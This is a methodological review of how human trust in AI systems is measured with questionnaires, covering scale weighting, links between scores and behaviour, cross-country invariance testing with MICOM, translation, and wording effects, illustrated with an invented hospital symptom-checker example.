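In this invented example, different trust scales can lead a hospital to opposite decisions even when every patient answers honestly and the researchers make no mistakes. The hospital is choosing between two symptom checkers. Patients think System X, made by an insurer, is excellent at finding the causes of symptoms, but they suspect it serves the insurer. They think System Y, made by a charity, is somewhat less expert but much better-intentioned. They rate both systems from 1 to 5.

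| | System X | System Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.5 | 3.8 | X |
| Benevolence | 2.0 | 3.6 | Y |
| Average of the two | 3.25 | 3.7 | Y |
| Three competence items and one benevolence item | 3.88 | 3.75 | X |

Patients appear to trust X more on a scale with only competence items and Y more on a scale that averages competence and benevolence, but both results correctly summarize the same opinions.

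The last row is more troubling because that scale covers both qualities and X still comes out ahead. If competence has a weight of w and benevolence a weight of 1 − w, X scores higher when

4.5w + 2.0(1 − w) > 3.8w + 3.6(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.7w > 1.6(1 − w), so w must exceed 1.6 / 2.3, or about 0.70. Competence has a weight of 0.75 when it accounts for three of four items, and 0.67 when it accounts for two of three. Dropping one weak competence item for statistical reasons could therefore change which product the hospital buys.

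A reversal can happen only if each system is better at something. If Y were also more competent, it would score higher under every weighting. Tests that compare good systems with bad ones therefore can't reveal reversals. They seem most likely between competing products that are all fairly good, where one might be more accurate and another more candid or more protective of users' data. How often reversals happen is unknown, because finding out would take studies that gave several scales to the users of several such products.

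### One scale, several scales or a more precise name

Bach and colleagues recommend a validated tool that works across different settings, and suggest the HCTS. They argue that researchers can't build on each other's results if everyone understands and measures trust differently. Two of the paper's five authors, Beltrão and Sousa, also develop the HCTS, but the argument doesn't depend on which scale researchers choose. If all 16 survey studies in the review had used the same items, readers could at least have compared the answers.

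The TPA shows the limits of this approach. Scharowski and colleagues describe it as by far the most frequently used questionnaire in research on people and AI, which makes it the nearest thing to a standard. Yet researchers still change its items and disagree about whether to report one score or two. A standard would have to fix a questionnaire's wording, response scale and scoring as well as its name. Scharowski and colleagues try to do this for Hoffman's scale by advising researchers to keep the exact wording and the five response options, reverse-score item 6 and average all eight items.

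Using the same scale everywhere would make results easier to reproduce, but it would also hide whatever that scale does not measure. If every hospital used Hoffman's scale, they might all agree that System X is the more trusted, and nobody would learn about patients' suspicions.

Bach and colleagues also recommend choosing the definition of trust that suits the context, which works against the previous recommendation. They think Mayer and colleagues' definition may fit systems whose output has a large personal impact, such as those for health or finance, and Lee and See's may fit systems with less impact, such as complex information systems at work. This is sensible for a single study, but if patients and hospital staff use the same symptom checker, researchers following this advice might measure the two groups' trust differently and be unable to compare them. Alsaid and colleagues also give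 guidelines for choosing a questionnaire, based on their comparison of existing ones.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) combines four measures of trust to capture "distinct but complementary aspects of trust". Participants rated a human adviser on an inventory of epistemic trustworthiness, which is how far someone deserves to be believed as a source of knowledge. They also answered three general trust items about the adviser and, if the adviser had used an AI assistant, answered the same items about the assistant and about the two as a team. Finally, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100 and reported whether they would use the adviser again.

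*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) applies nearly the same set of measures to a medical technician, with 166 participants. Sessions averaged about 14 minutes, so a battery like this is practical for an online experiment. The battery's best feature is its three parallel sets of items. A patient might trust a technician, distrust the technician's AI assistant and have doubts about the two together, and a single question about "the system" would hide these differences.

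However, using several measures makes false alarms more likely. If five independent measures each have a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Trust measures are correlated, so the actual figure is lower, but still above 5%. Researchers who use several measures should name their main one before collecting data. Otherwise they can choose whichever gives the most interesting result, and readers can't tell.

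The easiest remedy is to name what the items measured. The hospital's researchers could write that patients consider X more competent and Y more benevolent, rather than that patients trust X more than Y. This would require no new questions and would remove the apparent contradiction between the two scales. Researchers could start with Akyurt's codes and keep "overall trust" for items such as "I can trust it". However, the labels have to reflect distinctions that respondents actually make.

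Even after the dimensions are named, someone has to decide how much suspicion about the insurer should count against better advice before the hospital can choose which checker to buy. With a single trust score, whoever wrote the items has already made that decision, probably without thinking about this hospital. Researchers who report a total can reduce this problem by also publishing the average for each item, so that a hospital with different priorities can apply its own weights.

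## Do trust scores predict what people do?

A hospital choosing between trust scales could pick the one that best predicts what patients do with its symptom checker. Predicting behaviour is a harder test for a scale than comparison with another questionnaire. Zana Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2020 that subjective measures can mislead researchers who evaluate explainable AI. Benk and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as one of several in which behavioural measures did not match self-reports.

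### The behaviours that researchers record

Researchers mostly compare questionnaires with four kinds of behaviour. Trust can affect all of them, but so can other things.

| Behaviour | What researchers record | What can change it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often a person's final answer matches the system's | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
| Switching | How often people who first disagreed adopt the system's answer | Confidence in their own answer, and how well the system argues |
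| Checking | How often people look at the system's work or its evidence | The effort of checking, time pressure and other tasks |
| Taking back control | How often people override the system or turn it off | Workload, skill at the task and lack of an alternative |

People often agree with a system by coincidence. Suppose a patient and a symptom checker both judge whether she needs a doctor. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases, even if she never reads its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises the same objection to counting agreement. Coincidental agreement may also reduce checking, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they already agree with its conclusion.

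Measuring how often people switch answers excludes coincidental agreement, because it counts only cases where the person started with a different answer. But the switching rate depends heavily on how sure people were of that answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for a particular answer. In the first two experiments, the last discussion was about the question a person had been least sure of, and the model persuaded them 84% of the time. In the third, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model persuaded them only 42% of the time.

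Some people also rarely change their minds, whether the advice comes from an AI or a person. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents from the US Military Academy at West Point changed their minds about half as often as the general public. They switched in 6.5% of cases after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, so their low rate is not evidence that they distrust AI in particular.

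People check an AI's evidence less when they have an easier source of information. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight AI verdicts on factual claims. Everyone could open two documents containing the AI's evidence. Of the people who saw no explanation of the verdict, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. The explanations made no difference to how much people said they trusted the system. A researcher who measured distrust by how often people checked would have found a large effect that did not appear in the questionnaire scores.

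Whether people take back control from a system depends partly on how well they think they would do without it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found support for this model in a warehouse management experiment. The further people's trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used the automation. A doctor and a patient could therefore trust a symptom checker equally, but only the patient would follow it because the doctor is more confident in their own judgment.

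### Weak correlations with older automation

Patton also reviewed studies, mostly of older automation, that measured both trust and behaviour. The 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of a system, or agreement with it, averaged about 0.15, which means that trust accounted for only about 2% of the variance in behaviour.

If the hospital's trust scores were related to behaviour this weakly, they would hardly help it find patients who ignore advice. Assuming both measures were normally distributed, about 55% of the more trusting half of patients would also be in the half that followed advice more often, compared with 50% if trust and behaviour were unrelated.

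The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from an experiment with only six people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. The spread is therefore partly due to chance, and not every high or low result needs its own explanation.

Patton suggested that eye movements might be a better behavioural measure of trust, because people who trusted a system more looked at it less (an average correlation of −0.31). But that average comes from only three correlations in two studies, one with 35 people and one with six. Patton left out a third study, in which people had to choose to reveal extra information before accepting or rejecting advice. In that study, more trusting people checked more (a correlation of 0.35). Patton sensibly separated it because a glance takes much less effort than opening and reading something, but this difference also means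 that "monitoring" covers different behaviours.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a version of the review, also covers experiments in which researchers made automation more or less reliable. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as use of the system. So trust and use can both increase when a system improves, even though the people who trust it most are not necessarily those who use it most. A hospital that improved its symptom checker could reasonably expect higher trust scores and more use, but might still be unable to predict from the scores which patients would follow its advice.

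Measures can also disagree when people experience a real machine. In *In the Rough*, Tenhundfeld, Forsyth and colleagues (2024) used several techniques to assess passengers' trust in a self-driving golf cart and found "little to no convergence across measures". They noted that such techniques differ in the tasks they suit and in timescale. For example, passengers give an overall judgement in a questionnaire after a ride, while a bodily signal may change within seconds at a sharp bend. The result is a reason not to substitute one measure for another, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, measured trust.

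### Experiments with language models

Warren and colleagues found a stronger relationship. For each of eight claims, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They then filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Trust and use of the verdicts had a correlation of 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variance in use. In the hospital example, a correlation of this size would put 64% of the more trusting patients in the half that followed advice more often.

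Participants reported their trust after making their decisions, so it is unclear which influenced the other. People who trusted the AI may have used its verdicts, but using the verdicts may also have led them to report more trust, to match what they had just done. People who trusted the AI less also said more often that they had based their decisions on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29 with trust). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

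Warren and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and use of the verdicts, but negative correlations within each of their three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures can't all be right, because the groups hardly differed in average trust or use. The positive figure is more plausible, since it fits the participants' comments and the result for evidence, but someone should recalculate it from the data before relying on it.

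Jones and colleagues also compared ratings with behaviour. Some people talked to an assistant that had given correct advice in earlier conversations, and others to one that had been right half the time or never. The researchers asked for separate ratings, such as how reliable or deceptive the assistant seemed, instead of using an established trust scale.

These ratings mostly matched behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people followed a language model's advice 90% of the time when it had a perfect record and 55% of the time when its record was mixed. They also rated the model with the perfect record as more reliable. When the advisor was another person, a better record did not significantly affect how often people followed the advice or how reliable they thought the advisor was.

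In some cases, people's ratings did not match their behavior. They gave one assistant an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed it in 61% of the final conversations. In the third experiment, people who never learned the correct answers rated the helpful and unhelpful assistants differently for deceptiveness, but did not follow them at significantly different rates (38% for the helpful one and 48% for the unhelpful one). People may follow an advisor they suspect because they have no better answer than the one it argued for.

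In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a language model. They then answered a question about trust and played a game with real incentives, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. Making the chatbot more humanlike did not significantly raise either measure overall. This is weak evidence that the two measures agree, because unrelated measures can also both stay the same. The question was about trust in AI in general, while the game involved one chatbot and probably also reflected how much people like to gamble.

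*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed what they did when there were incentives. One item in its measure of trustworthiness was that the advisor "consistently gave their best answer". Someone can agree with that and still decide the answer is not good enough to act on.

People may also rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because social barriers discouraged them from asking the experts. If their university used a trust questionnaire to predict where they would go for help, it would probably predict wrongly that they would rely more on the experts.

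*Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids the ordering problem in Warren and colleagues' study by asking participants to rate their trust after each decision. The researchers then look at whether participants who initially disagree with the AI on the next decision switch to its answer. Because that decision comes later, it can't have influenced the rating. The researchers also note that in earlier studies, general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI.

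In a study like this, researchers can correlate trust with individual decisions or with the average behaviour of people who gave similar ratings. Averaging can make a weak relationship look almost perfect. Suppose equal numbers of people give each trust rating from 0 to 10, and the share who switch rises by two percentage points per point of trust, from 30% at 0 to 50% at 10. The standard deviation of the ratings is 3.16, and that of individual decisions (0 or 1) is 0.49, so the correlation between them is 0.02 × 3.16 / 0.49, or 0.13. But the eleven averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. The correlation of 0.13 is the relevant one for predicting what a particular patient will do.

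### Why intentions are easier to predict than actions

Models that included trust scores accounted for over 70% of the variance in people's intentions in the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, compared with 2% of the variance in behaviour in Patton's review. One reason is that trust items and intention items have similar meanings. Participants rated whether they could trust the system and whether they would follow its recommendation. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to depend on someone, so by their definition the intention items partly measure trust too. McGrath and colleagues also chose the short form's items partly for their correlation with intentions, which gives the short form a further advantage in predicting them.

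The other reason is that both measures come from the same person, on the same seven-point scale, a few minutes apart. Someone who tends to pick high numbers, is in a good mood or wants to seem consistent may give higher answers to both sets of questions. Psychologists call this common-method bias.

A simple example gives an idea of its size. Suppose trust and intention really correlate at 0.5. In each score, 60% of the variance reflects the attitude or intention, 20% reflects rating habits that affect both scores equally, and 20% is random error. If the habits are unrelated to trust and intention themselves, the observed correlation is

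0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.50

Suppose researchers replace the intention score with an equally accurate record of behaviour, and trust is as closely related to behaviour as it was to intention. Rating habits no longer affect both measures, so the correlation falls to 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. The trust score then accounts for 9% of the variance in recorded behaviour, compared with 25% of the variance in intention scores, although the underlying relationship is equally strong.

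McGrath and colleagues also asked participants to judge systems in short stories, where nothing could stop them from doing what they intended. Someone reading about a symptom checker, for example, can say she would ignore bad advice without having to find a doctor. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that social influences and practical difficulties can keep people from acting on their intentions, and call for studies of actual behaviour.

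### Two readings of a weak correlation

A weak correlation between trust scores and behaviour could mean that the questionnaire fails to measure trust, or measures something too vague to matter when people make decisions. It could also mean that the questionnaire works but trust is only one of the reasons people rely on a system. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that researchers should measure trust, reliance and dependency separately.

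How researchers interpret the correlation between trust scores and behavior can depend on what they say the scale measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.425 as Warren and colleagues, but interprets the trust questionnaire as "essentially measuring subjective reliance". If the questionnaire measures how much people think they rely on the system, a higher correlation is desirable, and a weak one means they misjudge their own behavior. If it measures an attitude, a patient can report that attitude accurately and still act differently.

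Both readings assume that researchers measured behaviour well. Jones and colleagues' main measure was a single final decision, which is about as thin a basis as a questionnaire with one item. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour)

Suppose trust correlates at 0.5 with a person's general tendency to follow advice, and the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9. Suppose also that any two of a person's decisions to follow advice or not correlate at only 0.1, because each also depends on the question being answered. With one decision per person, the expected correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.15. With eight decisions, the formula for alpha gives the behaviour measure a reliability of 0.47, and the expected correlation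 rises to 0.33. Researchers who find a weak correlation therefore need to rule out a poor measure of behaviour before blaming the questionnaire.

With enough decisions per person, they could use the following tests to decide between the two readings.

| Test | Expected result if the questionnaire fails | Expected result if trust and reliance differ |
|---|---|---|
| Give people time and a real alternative | The correlation stays weak | The correlation rises |
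| Take self-confidence and workload into account | The trust score still adds almost nothing | The trust score adds to the prediction |
| Use another measure of trust | It predicts behaviour much better | It does little better |
| Make the system noticeably worse | Behaviour changes but the score does not | Both change, perhaps by different amounts |

The evidence so far mostly suggests that trust and reliance differ. In Patton and Wickens's review, trust ratings rose with system reliability, which suggests that the questionnaires measure something relevant. In two further experiments on detecting hostile ships, Patton also found that people's use of a system was linked to the gap between their trust in it and their self-confidence.

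Patton expected that overloaded people would depend on automation whether or not they trusted it. Too few studies had reported correlations at different levels of workload for her to test this properly, and the three that allowed a comparison gave conflicting results. None of this evidence shows that every trust questionnaire is valid, since some could measure trust well and others badly.

A hospital could run the first test by asking its own patients to fill in a trust questionnaire about the symptom checker, then recording over the following year whether they followed the checker's advice when the clinic was open and when it was closed. If the scores predicted who followed the advice when the clinic was open but not when it was closed, the questionnaire would be measuring something real that matters only when patients have a choice. If, over many decisions, the scores did not predict who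 followed the advice even when the clinic was open, the hospital would have good reason to try a different questionnaire.

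## Comparing scores across countries, languages and systems

A questionnaire can work well for one hospital's patients and still mislead anyone who compares them with patients elsewhere. Suppose users in two countries trust the same symptom checker equally. They fill in the HCTS, which includes the statement that interacting with the program is risky. In the second country, the translator has chosen a word for "risky" that covers anything with an uncertain outcome. Users there answer 4 on average, while users in the first country answer 2. Researchers reverse these answers, so the item adds 2 points to the trust score in the second country and 4 in the first.

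If the other eight items average 4 in both countries, the first country's average is 4.00 and the second's is (8 × 4 + 2) / 9, or 3.78. With 120 users per country and a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the gap is almost three standard errors. The company would conclude that people in the second country trust its program less, even though the only difference is how they read one word. Surveying more people would make this false conclusion look more certain.

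A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same level of trust tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. To test this with factor analysis, researchers add a starting point to the earlier formula for an answer:

answer to item i = τᵢ + λᵢ × factor + remainder

The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer of someone whose factor score is zero. *Measurement Equivalence/Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists several types of invariance, which researchers usually test in order. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in each group. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, and scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. The company's questionnaire has configural and metric invariance but not scalar invariance, because users in the second country rate the risk item two points higher than users in the first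 country with the same level of trust.

When respondents in one country misread an item, researchers using a factor model can let that item's intercept differ between countries and use the other items to compare them. According to *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, comparing groups on a factor requires equal loadings and intercepts for most items, not all. But researchers usually compare plain averages, which include the misread item without any correction.

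### The three steps of MICOM

The HCTS's developers use PLS-SEM, which does not estimate common factors, so they need a different test. *Testing measurement invariance of composites using partial least squares* (Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt, 2016) proposed one called MICOM (measurement invariance of composite models).

In the first step, configural invariance, researchers check that they have used the same items, data treatment and software settings in every group.

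The second step, compositional invariance, concerns the weights that PLS-SEM gives to the items of a construct. Researchers estimate the weights separately in two groups and then apply both sets to everyone's answers, which gives each person two scores for the same construct. They calculate

c = correlation between the scores with group 1's weights and the scores with group 2's weights

If the construct has the same composition in both groups, c is 1. Real samples always differ a little, so the researchers randomly reassign people to the two groups, perhaps 1,000 times, and recalculate c each time. If fewer than 5% of the recalculated values are as low as the original, they conclude that the composition differs.

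In the third step, researchers use the same kind of shuffling to test whether the groups have equal means and variances on each construct. Groups that pass the first two steps have partial invariance, so researchers can compare their path coefficients. If the groups also pass the third, they have full invariance, and researchers can pool their data. SmartPLS's *Measurement Invariance Assessment (MICOM)*, a guide for users of PLS-SEM software, explains that unless these tests are run first, a difference in path coefficients could come from the measurement rather than from the relationships between constructs.

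Researchers using MICOM would probably miss the company's problem with "risky". Adding two points to everyone's answer changes the average but not the correlations between items, and the weights depend on the correlations. The researchers would therefore see nothing wrong in the second step. In the third step, they would see that the countries differ in perceived risk, but they could not tell whether the users' opinion or the translator's choice of word caused the difference.

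People in two countries may really differ in how much they trust a program, and a questionnaire should detect that, so unequal means are not a fault in the measurement. If researchers could compare only groups with equal means, they would never find a difference.

### Five countries and police facial recognition

Beltrão and colleagues applied MICOM to HCTS ratings of police facial recognition, which they collected in 2023 and 2024 from 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia. Everyone could answer in English, and the researchers also offered Portuguese in Brazil, Estonian in Estonia, Mongolian and Chinese in Mongolia, Chinese and Malay in Malaysia, and Chinese, Malay and Tamil in Singapore. Native speakers checked the translations by translating them back.

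They treated the first step as passed because the items, procedure and software settings were the same everywhere. But two Malaysians could have read the questionnaire in different languages, and the published results are broken down only by country. Differences between countries could therefore come from the translations.

One of the two items they removed, about having to be cautious, shared 84% of its variance with the perceived risk construct in Estonia but none in Mongolia, where people's answers about caution were unrelated to how risky they thought the systems were. The other, that the systems have all the functions one would expect from AI, was weakest in Estonia and Singapore. After the removal, one problem remained with the item "It is risky to interact with" the systems, which shared 84% of its variance with perceived risk in Estonia but only 39% in Malaysia.

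For the second step, Beltrão and colleagues compared the composition of five constructs (the four in the HCTS, plus trust) in all ten pairs of countries. Only three pairs passed on every construct: Brazil and Singapore, Singapore and Estonia, and Malaysia and Mongolia. The other seven each failed on one to three constructs.

These failures are less serious for the HCTS than they look. Ten of the 50 tests failed, where chance alone would produce two or three, so some of the differences are probably real. But five of the ten failures were for the trust construct, which is not part of the nine-item score. On the other four constructs alone, six of the ten pairs would have passed, and competence passed in every pair.

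The published tables also give only p-values, not the values of c, so readers can't tell how large the differences were. The differences could be small even if the weights look quite different. Suppose a construct has two items that correlate at 0.6, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in one country and 0.7 and 0.3 in another. Then c is 0.98, and either set of weights would rank people in nearly the same order.

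The HCTS score is a plain average of the same items in every country. Practitioners comparing countries need to know whether people understand those items in the same way, and the caution item suggests that they sometimes don't. There is also some doubt about whether perceived risk should lower the score equally everywhere. The correlation between perceived risk and trust was −0.58 in Estonia but only −0.22 in Mongolia, so subtracting risk from a trust score makes more sense for Estonians.

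In the third step, no pair of countries had equal means on all five constructs. Estonia's mean for trust differed from those of the other four countries, which did not differ significantly from one another. The tables don't show whether Estonians trusted the systems more or less. Three pairs had equal variances on every construct, but only one, Singapore and Estonia, had also passed the second step. Beltrão and colleagues concluded that researchers should not pool the data and should compare countries only with caution.

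Under MICOM's rules, Beltrão and colleagues should have stopped after the second step for most pairs. They acknowledged this and said they continued in order to explore the data. One referee found the justification weak and wanted more discussion of how partial invariance affects cross-cultural comparisons.

### What makes people trust the system in each country

Beltrão and colleagues also estimated how strongly each construct predicted trust. The table gives their path coefficients and the share of young adults in each sample.

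| | Brazil | Malaysia | Mongolia | Singapore | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 133 | 107 | 120 | 109 | 117 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 70% | 71% | 44% | 2% | 12% |
| Benevolence | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.346 | 0.133 | 0.162 |
| Competence | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.220 | 0.414 | 0.330 |
| Perceived risk | −0.243 | −0.066 | −0.155 | −0.134 | −0.116 |
| Structural assurance | 0.244 | 0.293 | 0.404 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

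Benevolence outweighs competence in Brazil, Malaysia and Mongolia, while the reverse is true in Singapore and Estonia. Beltrão and colleagues' coefficients show this pattern, but one part of their discussion wrongly says that competence has the higher weight in the first three countries. They describe the groups correctly later, when they suggest that developers emphasise support for users in the first group and technical quality in the second.

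Only eight of the 40 differences between countries in these coefficients were statistically significant, and Beltrão and colleagues call their grouping speculative. But the results fit the grouping better than that count suggests. Seven of the eight significant differences were in benevolence or competence between countries in different groups, and no difference in either coefficient within a group came close to significance. This fit is partly circular, since the researchers formed the groups by looking at the coefficients. The best-supported contrast is between Brazil and Singapore, the only pair from different groups to pass the composition test. Competence was a significantly stronger predictor in Singapore (p = 0.011), while the difference for benevolence was not quite significant (p = 0.056).

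Even so, the difference may come from age rather than national culture. The three countries where benevolence counts for more also have the youngest samples. Perhaps younger people everywhere care more about whether a system acts in their interest, or older people care more about whether it works. The samples differ in other ways too. For example, women made up 31% of the Brazilian sample and 67% of the Singaporean one. Beltrão and colleagues have published their data, so someone could start by comparing younger and older Mongolians, though with only 120 people the result would be imprecise.

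Beltrão and colleagues chose the five countries because they differ on three of Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a widely used and much criticised set of national scores. These scores did little to explain the results. Singapore and Estonia had the most similar results but are far apart on power distance, the acceptance of unequal power (74 and 40), and on uncertainty avoidance, a dislike of ambiguity (8 and 60). They have the two highest scores for individualism, which Beltrão and colleagues suggest might lead to similar views on autonomy and privacy. But with five countries and several dimensions, it is easy to find a dimension that happens to match the results.

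*Factors Influencing Trust Assessment in Technology* describes a smaller study in which 91 users and five designers tried out the 12-item HCTS on WhatsApp. The paper recommends that comparisons between cultures combine the scale with other information, such as gender differences and views on privacy. For the five-country study, age would be the first information to add.

### Translating a scale or writing a new one

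A translated scale can work well in its own language without giving scores that match the original's. Pinto and colleagues tested their Portuguese HCTS for collaborative robots on 239 people. A model in which a general trust factor accounts for the correlations between narrower factors fitted the data fairly well (CFI = 0.94, RMSEA = 0.05, SRMR = 0.04), which supports adding up the eleven Portuguese items. It doesn't show that a score of 3.5 means the same in Portuguese as in English, because that comparison needs answers to both versions. They also adapted the scale to robots when they translated it, so if their scores differed from those of an English study about software, it would be unclear whether the language or the type of system caused the difference.

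Scores can also be hard to compare within one language. Pinto and colleagues found a significant difference in trust scores between men and women (p = 0.04), which could reflect their opinions of the robots or how they read the items. A hospital in Singapore could separate the effect of language from opinion by asking bilingual patients to rate a symptom checker, with each patient randomly given the English or the Malay version of the scale. The two groups should trust the symptom checker equally on average, so a clear gap in their scores would suggest that the translation affected the answers.

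Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022) examined a Chinese translation of the TPA in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) accepted that this translation performs much like the English original, but objected that the TPA is not based on a theory of trust. They therefore wrote 21 items in Chinese, seven for each of Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose).

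In their first sample, 326 people with no experience of highly automated cars, the items on performance and process formed a single factor, and most of the purpose items, those on faith and benevolence, formed another. A second sample of 300 gave the same two factors for a less automated car. When these 300 people rated their phone's satellite navigation, which nearly all of them had used, their answers formed three factors. Cui and colleagues concluded that trust has a different structure before and after use, so they made two versions of the scale and tested both on other products. The version for new products fitted answers about an automated garage and temperature-controlled clothing (CFI = 0.958), and the version for familiar products fitted answers about robot vacuums and payment by facial recognition slightly less well (CFI = 0.943).

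It seems plausible that people need some experience with a product before they can distinguish what it does from how it works. But Cui and colleagues, as they acknowledge, asked about different products before and after use, so differences between the products could explain the change. The three factors also matched the theory only roughly. An item about understanding how the system works should have grouped with process, but it grouped with faith and benevolence.

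The two versions make it hard to tell whether experience raises trust. The first has 14 items and the second has 11, and they share only eight. If a hospital used the first before patients tried a symptom checker and the second a month later, it could not subtract one average from the other. It could compare the eight shared items, but if the structure of trust does change with use, patients may interpret even those differently the second time.

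Cui and colleagues found that different items failed for different systems, and they advise researchers to add or remove items to suit the product. This would probably measure each product better but make products harder to compare. The blanks in the HCTS keep the statements the same across products, but people can still interpret them differently. A patient who rates whether a symptom checker could have "negative consequences" is probably thinking of her own health, while someone who rates police cameras may be thinking of a stranger's wrongful arrest.

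### Replacing "the system" with "the AI"

Researchers often change what a questionnaire asks about. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI alter borrowed items. Kohn and colleagues found that home-made scales were the most common way to measure trust in automation, and that researchers had modified some of them so heavily that nobody could trace them to a source. Many of these scales were a single question about how much people trust the system.

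Leaving the wording unchanged can also cause errors. In a pilot test for *Humans vs. Robots*, an experiment on pointing gestures, participants saw a video of either a robot or a human hand. Some who saw the human hand thought "the system" in the trust items meant the stage set-up around it. The researchers replaced "system" with "arm" throughout, although they knew of advice against such changes. The change was reasonable, since consistent wording doesn't help if people rate the wrong object, but it makes the scores harder to compare with those from studies that kept "system".

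Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested how much a system's name alone affects trust. Each of 622 people read one short story, in which a system either evaluated a call-centre worker from recordings of his calls or assigned a factory worker machinery to check. Within each scenario, only the system's name varied, except in one version where a human manager made the decision. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system or manager to do the task well.

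| Who or what decides | Trust in evaluating the worker | Trust in assigning the work |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence" to evaluate a worker, a difference of about one standard deviation. But the statistical model had the lowest score of all for assigning work, so no fixed correction can convert ratings of "an algorithm" into ratings of "an AI". The task affected trust more than the name did, with "artificial intelligence" scoring 2.46 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating a person.

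Even when the story was the same, the name used for the machine could also change whether a study concluded that people trust machines less than managers. When the task was assigning work, people trusted the manager significantly more than an "algorithm" or an "artificial intelligence", but not significantly more than a "computer program" or a "robot".

Changing "system" to "AI", the change trust researchers most often need to worry about, had a much smaller effect. "Automated system" scored 0.29 points higher than "artificial intelligence" for evaluation and 0.08 points lower for assignment, and neither difference was significant. With just over 40 people per version, however, the evaluation result is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for "artificial intelligence" to one of nearly 0.8 points for "automated system".

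Langer and colleagues changed the name in the story as well as in the question, and participants knew little else about the system. The effect of rewording an item may be smaller for patients who have used a symptom checker for a month and know what it does. It may also be smaller on a scale with more items. The name had no significant effect on a seven-item measure of procedural justice in the same experiment, and Langer and colleagues suggest that effects on separate items may have cancelled out. But that scale measured a different construct, and averaging would not remove the effect if the word "AI" lowered every answer.

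Another experiment, with 397 people, suggests why names matter. When the terms appeared without a story, people rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than a "computer" (2.39 against 1.65 out of 5) and more capable than a "sophisticated statistical model" (4.01 against 3.44). People thus trusted the statistical model more than AI to evaluate a worker, but rated it as less capable. A hospital that renamed its symptom checker "an AI" might make it seem both more capable and less trustworthy.

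The verbs in a questionnaire may also affect scores. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, note the criticism that attributing human characteristics to AI creates misleading expectations. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) discusses a related argument, that such language makes AI systems seem more powerful and hides their harms. Trust questionnaires also use this language. HCTS respondents, for example, rate whether a program is "interested in" their needs. That phrase sounds more natural about "the assistant" than about "the system", so replacing "the system" with "the assistant" might raise agreement even if the program stays the same.

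A team that has to change the wording can measure the effect by giving half its respondents the old version and half the new one. Scharowski and colleagues did not make this comparison, because they put "AI" into the TPA for everyone. The team would need about 250 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.2. A hospital with only 60 patients to survey would do better to choose one wording and keep it for every product it compares.

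## What a high or low score means

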